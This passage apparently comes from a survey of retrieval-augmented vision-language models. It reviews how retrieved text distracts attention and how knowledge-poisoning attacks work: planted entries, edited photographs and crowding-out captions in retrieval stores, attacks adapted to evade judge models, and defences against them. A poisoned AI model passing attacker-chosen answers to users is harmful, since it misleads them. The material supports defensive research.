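Retrieved text can spoil an answer even when it is relevant and accurate. In *When RAG Hurts*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) attribute this to "attention distraction". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved text to a model's input.) When they added relevant text, the share of attention that several models gave to the picture fell by 12.1% to 41.1%. The attention still on the picture also shifted from the parts that mattered for the question to the background.

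A lower share is partly unavoidable. Attention weights add up to one, so any additional text takes some of the total. The shift within the picture is more informative, and so is the effect of an attempt to correct it. The researchers' method, MAD-RAG, puts the question into the input twice, once after the picture and once after the retrieved text. It then mixes the results that the model computes at each layer for the two copies:

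result = α × (question after picture) + (1 − α) × (question after text).

With α = 0.5, both count equally. The first copy comes before the retrieved text, so that text can't influence it.

The method was especially useful when retrieval was poor. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on InfoSeek with an ordinary search program. Its accuracy without any retrieved text was 8.01%.

| Passages retrieved | Ordinary retrieval (%) | MAD-RAG (%) |
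|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.21 | 27.32 |
| 3 | 15.68 | 22.81 |
| 5 | 9.86 | 21.20 |

With ordinary retrieval, five passages were hardly better than none. The most relevant passage helped, but the others cancelled most of the benefit, as in the tests of small models with added facts.

The researchers also report that MAD-RAG corrected up to 74.68% of the answers that retrieval had spoiled. This figure covers only cases in which ordinary retrieval had failed, so changing the input could improve the result but not worsen it. The overall gains are a better guide. With relevant passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained between 1.1 and 2.7 points on three datasets. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 4.8 points on one of them, OK-VQA, but 4.2 of those points came from simply repeating the question.

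Retrieval errors reduce accuracy even with stronger models. *CrossModalQA* (2026) tests questions that require a system to combine several articles and images. All the retrieval methods tested did worse than GPT-4o answering without retrieval, because of retrieval failures. Supplying the right evidence improved accuracy much more than using a stronger model to write the answers.

### Deciding when to ignore the added text

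If added text can spoil a right answer, a system could use it only when the model needs help. *A Knowledge Noise Mitigation Framework for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a confidence threshold. Its system, KF-VQA, first gives a language model a description of the picture and gets an answer without retrieved knowledge. It then multiplies the probabilities the model assigned to each part of the answer to get a confidence score. If the score is above 0.8, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, it adds retrieved knowledge and tries again.

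The system also searches with a few keywords instead of a long description, and extracts the useful parts of what it finds. On about 5,000 questions from OK-VQA, the researchers added these components one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No retrieved knowledge | 61.3 |
| Knowledge from long searches | 60.4 |
| Knowledge from short searches | 61.5 |
| Short searches and filtering | 62.4 |
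| Short searches, filtering and the confidence threshold | 63.2 |

Unfiltered knowledge was slightly worse than none, and the full system was 1.9 points better. Each step made a net difference of only about 40 to 55 questions, so each component's contribution is uncertain.

A confidence threshold can't help when a model is confidently wrong. In the earlier heifer example, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.89, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 would have kept that answer without retrieving a fact to correct it. An attack may well produce this kind of confident error.

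Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, examine the model's internal representations instead of relying on its stated probabilities. Their system, MMA-RAG, uses Google to find pictures similar to the one in the question and takes a screenshot of the results. These results can be misleading because plants of different species may look almost the same. In one example, the model correctly identified a plant as belonging to the mint family on its own, but answered "horehound family" after seeing the search results.

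A small classifier reads the model's internal vectors, computed with and without the screenshot, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly only with the screenshot, only without it, in both cases or in neither. The researchers tried two rules for when to use the screenshot. The cautious rule uses it only if the classifier predicts that it will correct a wrong answer. The other rule uses it unless the classifier predicts that it will make a right answer wrong.

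MMA-RAG was more accurate than always using the screenshot for all three models on all three datasets, but by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, and by at most 0.6 points for Qwen2-VL. It also needs labelled examples to train its classifier, and it must run the search before deciding whether to use the results.

Deciding separately for each question whether to add knowledge also has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. If a model is confident about "Is this room clean?" but unsure about "Is this room neat?", KF-VQA would add knowledge only for the second question. The model would then answer two questions about the same photograph from different background information, which could create contradictions as well as prevent them. MMA-RAG's decision also depends on the question, so it could treat the two versions differently. Reusing the same knowledge for every question about a photograph would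 avoid this, but some questions would then come with facts they don't need.

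## False knowledge planted in the source, 2025–2026

To mislead a model that works only from a picture and a question, an attacker has to change one of the two. If the system also retrieves outside knowledge, the attacker can instead plant a false entry in the store it searches and wait for someone to ask about that subject. Researchers call this knowledge poisoning. The user's question and picture may be ordinary, so checking them would not reveal the attack.

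Added knowledge can defend a model only if it influences the model's output, but then planted falsehoods will influence the output too. The main studies of this problem measure wrong answers, not whether a model's explanations contradict each other.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker can usually add a few entries to the store but can't change the model, the retriever or the genuine entries. The studies differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a related attack that alters the user's picture instead of the store, so that the retriever finds the wrong entries.

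Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, give the example of a user who asks which building a photograph of the White House shows. The attacker wants the answer "Buckingham Palace". Two conditions must hold:

- **Retrieval.** The planted entry must resemble the question and picture more closely than the genuine entries do, so that the retriever returns it.
- **Generation.** The model must give the attacker's answer when it receives the planted entry.

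The overall success rate is therefore the share of questions for which the system retrieves the planted entry, multiplied by the share of those questions for which the model then follows it. A defence can work by reducing either share.

### Five entries in a store of 481,782

Liu, Yuan and colleagues chose 50 questions from InfoSeek and, for each one, planted five picture-text pairs in a store of 481,782 entries. The 250 planted pairs amount to about 0.05% of the store. For each question, the retriever gave the model the three closest entries.

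The tests used two kinds of planted entry. In mismatched entries, the picture and text don't belong together. An attacker can make these without any knowledge of the system, but a human moderator might notice them. In matching entries, the picture fits the text, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the retriever to make them.

Across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mismatched entries produced the attacker's answer for 98% of questions on average, and matching entries for 90%. Average accuracy fell from 94% to 2% with mismatched entries and to 6% with matching ones. On a second store, the attacks succeeded for 94% and 86% of questions. These models are now old, but their results differed little.

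The rates are so high partly because planted entries usually filled all three available places, so the model received three entries that agreed with each other and no genuine entry to contradict them.

### One page in a store of documents

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted only one image. They studied systems that store each document page as a screenshot, which preserves charts and tables. Their main store had 1,000 pages, and they combined three retrievers with three small vision-language models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

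When the attacker knew both models and targeted one question, the most favourable case for the attack, CLIP ranked the planted page first in every trial. Two newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, ranked it first in 40% to 80% of trials, depending on the combination of models. Each combination had only five trials.

The researchers scored the resulting answers by their similarity to the attacker's answer, with 1 for an exact match, so the scores are not success rates. When the model received only the planted page, the average scores ranged from 0.55 to 1.00. A score of 0.55 is weak evidence of success, because attacks prepared on the wrong models, which the retriever never returned, still scored 0.46. This is presumably because a false answer often resembles the true one.

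Attackers who did not know the models did much worse. The researchers asked two commercial models to generate planted pages. The retrievers ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash's pages first in 60% to 100% of trials, but the answers scored only 0.40 to 0.55. GPT-5's pages led to higher answer scores, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, but ranked first in only 20% to 40% of trials.

Shereen and colleagues also tried to disrupt every question with one page. When they had full knowledge of the system, the attack worked well against CLIP, which ranked the page first for 90% to 98% of questions. ColPali and GME never ranked it first.

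### One edited photograph

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, tested more recent models against an attacker who had no access to the system and controlled no text, but could plant one edited photograph per question. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, for example, the attacker could plant a picture of an ordinary-looking rooster with the wrong number of toes. An automatic caption would probably mention the rooster but not its toes, so a caption-based filter could easily miss the change.

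The experiments used 1,260 questions, stores of up to 30,000 photographs and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the largest stores, the attack succeeded on 40.16% to 65.40% of questions, depending on the model, the retrieval method and the store.

The retriever most likely to return the planted picture did so for 84.05% of questions. Given that picture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the attacker's answer 69.5% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an expected attack success rate of 58%. The highest success rate measured for Claude with this type of retrieval and the same store was 59%.

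The rates might be lower in practice because the stores contained general photographs and apparently no genuine pictures of each question's subject to compete with the planted one. The rates also cover only edits that passed an automatic check, although a real attacker could check pictures before planting them.

On questions the models had answered correctly without any picture, they still gave the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time after receiving a planted picture. Genuine pictures raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%, so a system that ignored all retrieved pictures would be safe from this attack but would lose that benefit.

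### Harm without a false statement

In some attacks, the planted entry contains no false claim. *FAIRP* (2026) describes an attacker who submits only pictures, and the system writes the captions itself. The captions are correct but irrelevant to the question, and the planted entries push useful ones out of the search results. The average success rate was 77.6% for attacks on a single question and 51.6% for attacks on a whole category.

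Such an attacker can make the model answer wrongly by depriving it of the evidence it needs, without giving it false information. Fact-checking the captions would not help, because they are true.

### Retrieving more items

If a system retrieves more entries, genuine ones may outweigh the planted one. When Shereen and colleagues retrieved five pages instead of one, attacks prepared for a single page failed. They then prepared new attacks for five pages. With CLIP, the average similarity to the attacker's answer recovered to 0.57, on a test where failed attacks scored about −0.1. With the newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, the new attacks also failed.

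This defence worked less well against edited photographs. In 180 cases where the planted picture ranked first, Liang and colleagues gave the models the top three pictures instead of one, and the attack's success rate fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%.

An attacker can also respond by planting more entries. In experiments by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, five matching entries planted for each question became much less effective when the system retrieved more than five items. With ten planted entries, the attack's success rate stayed near 100% for every number of retrieved items they tried.

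### Rewording the question

Because an attack prepared for one wording of a question might fail for another, Liu, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question five times. They also tried removing duplicate pictures and changing how the system searches. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InfoSeek, in percent. They tested the search changes on only 20 questions, so the undefended baseline for those tests differs slightly from the one shown.

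| Defence | Success of matching entries | Success of mismatched entries | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| Reworded questions | 74 | 95 | Not reported |
| Duplicate pictures removed | 94 | 54 | Not reported |
| Search by picture only | 60 | 85 | 35 |
| Search by text only | 75 | 40 | 15 |
| Separate searches, results combined | 65 | 85 | 60 |

Every defence left at least one kind of entry effective for 75% or more of questions. The changes to the search also did great damage when there was no attack. A program that removes hidden alterations from pictures lowered the success rate of matching entries by 66 percentage points on the second store. But it had little effect on mismatched entries, lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%, and took about 23 hours on four large processors.

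Rewording the question also did little to stop attacks in other studies. Shereen and colleagues found almost no effect, except that ColPali ranked the planted page first in 20% of trials instead of 60%. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) planted false captions and other metadata without changing the pictures, and their attack still worked when questions were reworded.

These results suggest two ways planted knowledge could affect explanations, although none of the studies tested this. If rewording the question stops the attack, a user who asks both versions may get two different answers about the same photograph, and the explanations for those answers could easily contradict each other. If the attack works for every wording, the model will be wrong in the same way each time, and a search for contradictions may find none.

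### A model that judges the retrieved items

Shereen and colleagues also had a second model judge whether the retrieved page was relevant, whether the answer followed from the page, and whether the answer addressed the question. They tested three models as judges. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 gave the attacked outputs average scores of 0.03 or less out of 1, so a system could have rejected nearly all of them. SmolVLM was much less reliable.

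The researchers then prepared new attacks that also aimed to fool a particular judge. Average scores with the same two judges were now between 0.79 and 1.00. The researchers conclude that a judge does not make the system robust, which is right if the attacker knows which judge the system uses. But attacks prepared against other judges still scored no more than 0.03 with these two. A judge that the attacker can't identify may therefore be a useful defence.

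Edited photographs are harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues planted them, a forgery detector blocked only 3.89%, and checks on automatically generated captions blocked 22.78%. The researchers did not adapt the attack to either filter.

### Better results from a hardened retriever

Several defences published in 2026 did much better. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing retriever to rank planted entries lower by adding trainable vectors equal to less than 1% of its size. At each training step, a program created new planted entries that were hard for the current retriever to detect, and the retriever learned to rank them below genuine ones. A penalty kept the retriever's treatment of genuine entries close to the original.

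The last column of the table shows how often the defended system, while under attack, gave the same answer as a system with a clean store.

| Attack | Dataset | Success without defence (%) | Success with defence (%) | Same answer as with a clean store (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye | Places365 | 81.15 | 6.66 | 93.18 |
| PoisonedEye | ImageNet | 62.67 | 4.40 | 95.40 |
| MM-PoisonRAG | WebQA | 87.00 | 0.64 | 80.21 |
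| Poisoned-MRAG, matching entries | InfoSeek | 60.00 | 12.00 | 70.00 |

The training entries resembled only the PoisonedEye attack, so the results for the other two attacks are especially encouraging. On InfoSeek, though, nearly a third of the answers still differed from those given with a clean store. In the one speed test, the defence made each query take 1.85 times as long.

The method relies on a weakness of many planted pictures, which are irrelevant pictures slightly altered to look relevant to the retriever. On Places365, average similarity to the question fell after training from 0.68 to 0.53 for planted entries and from 0.67 to 0.64 for genuine ones.

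An attacker who edits a photograph of a rooster doesn't need such a trick, because the photograph still shows a rooster. The defence might therefore do little against Vis-Poison, though the researchers did not test this. They trained the retriever against a constantly changing attacker, but their main experiments do not include an attacker who adapted to the finished retriever.

### Choosing which source to trust

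Another approach is designed for cases where false evidence gets through. In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) had a model answer each question three times: without retrieved evidence, with retrieved text only, and with both text and a picture. A selector, consisting of a language model followed by fixed rules, then chose one answer. If it rated the text weak, conflicting or suspicious, it used the answer given without retrieved evidence.

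They tested this on 110 questions that call for answers of several sentences. A language model scored how well reliable evidence supported each answer, from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o mini, the average scores were:

| Method | True text retrieved | False text retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved evidence | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| All retrieved evidence | 0.908 | 0.490 |
| Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 |

The selector recovered most of the loss from false text and kept most of the benefit of true text. It did so mainly by discarding the evidence, choosing the answer without retrieval in 98.9% of cases with false text. This works only when the model can answer well by itself. The models in the Vis-Poison experiments answered only about half of the questions correctly without a picture, so they would have lost much more.

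False pictures had little effect in this test when the text was true, changing scores by at most 0.026. The questions mostly depended on text, whereas the Vis-Poison questions depended on what the picture showed.

The selector also needs a capable model. With Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, it lowered the score for false text from 0.376 to 0.255. The false text was also not designed to fool the selector, as a determined attacker's would be. *VaccineRAG* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach by training a model to reason about each retrieved item before it answers.

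### Results from text-only systems

Attacks have succeeded even less often against defences for text-only retrieval. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports that attacks of a single type succeeded for 0% to 2% of questions on one dataset, and a mixture of attacks for 5%. When five documents from a mixture of attacks were planted for each question, undefended systems gave the attacker's answer for 64% to 88% of questions, depending on the dataset.

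*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a filter that removes documents whose internal representations differ from those of the rest. The filter kept attack success rates low even against attackers who knew how the whole system worked, although they had no direct access to the model that computes the representations. Its guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved documents are genuine. That condition would be met with the single planted page studied by Shereen and colleagues, but not in the attack by Liu, Yuan and colleagues, where nearly all of the retrieved entries were planted.

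A low attack success rate can also hide harm done by the defence. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. Existing defences stopped some attacks but also caused the system to give attacker-chosen answers where it had not done so undefended. Which defence looked best depended on how the researchers counted successes.

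### Which sources are most exposed

None of these studies planted false triplets in ConceptNet or tried to corrupt a language model that writes knowledge statements. Any comparison with those sources must therefore be based on how people build and use them.

An open web collection is the easiest to poison because anyone can publish a page or upload a picture. *CamoDocs* (2026), which presents an attack on text retrieval, considers planting documents realistic in public, user-editable or automatically collected sources, but harder where people review entries or strictly control what enters the store. A private store is not completely safe either, since an employee may be able to add documents.

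A fixed copy of a reviewed graph should be the safest of the three, because its users can inspect the triplets in advance and outsiders can't change them later. But volunteers contribute to ConceptNet, so someone could plant a false entry before a new version appears. A fixed copy keeps any errors it already contains, and KNOW's selection formula doesn't check for them.

Some models, such as those Raman and colleagues tested, seem to make little use of their triplets, so a planted false triplet would hardly harm them, but they would also gain little from true ones.

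An outsider can't plant a false entry in a language model that writes statements on demand, because it has no store of entries. They would have to influence its training data or, if it searches the web, the pages it finds. But the model's statements also depend on the question, so an attacker who can change the question, as in the word-swapping attacks, may be able to change the statements directly. A fixed graph is safer against this attacker only if the system selects facts using input the attacker can't change, such as the premise in e-SNLI.
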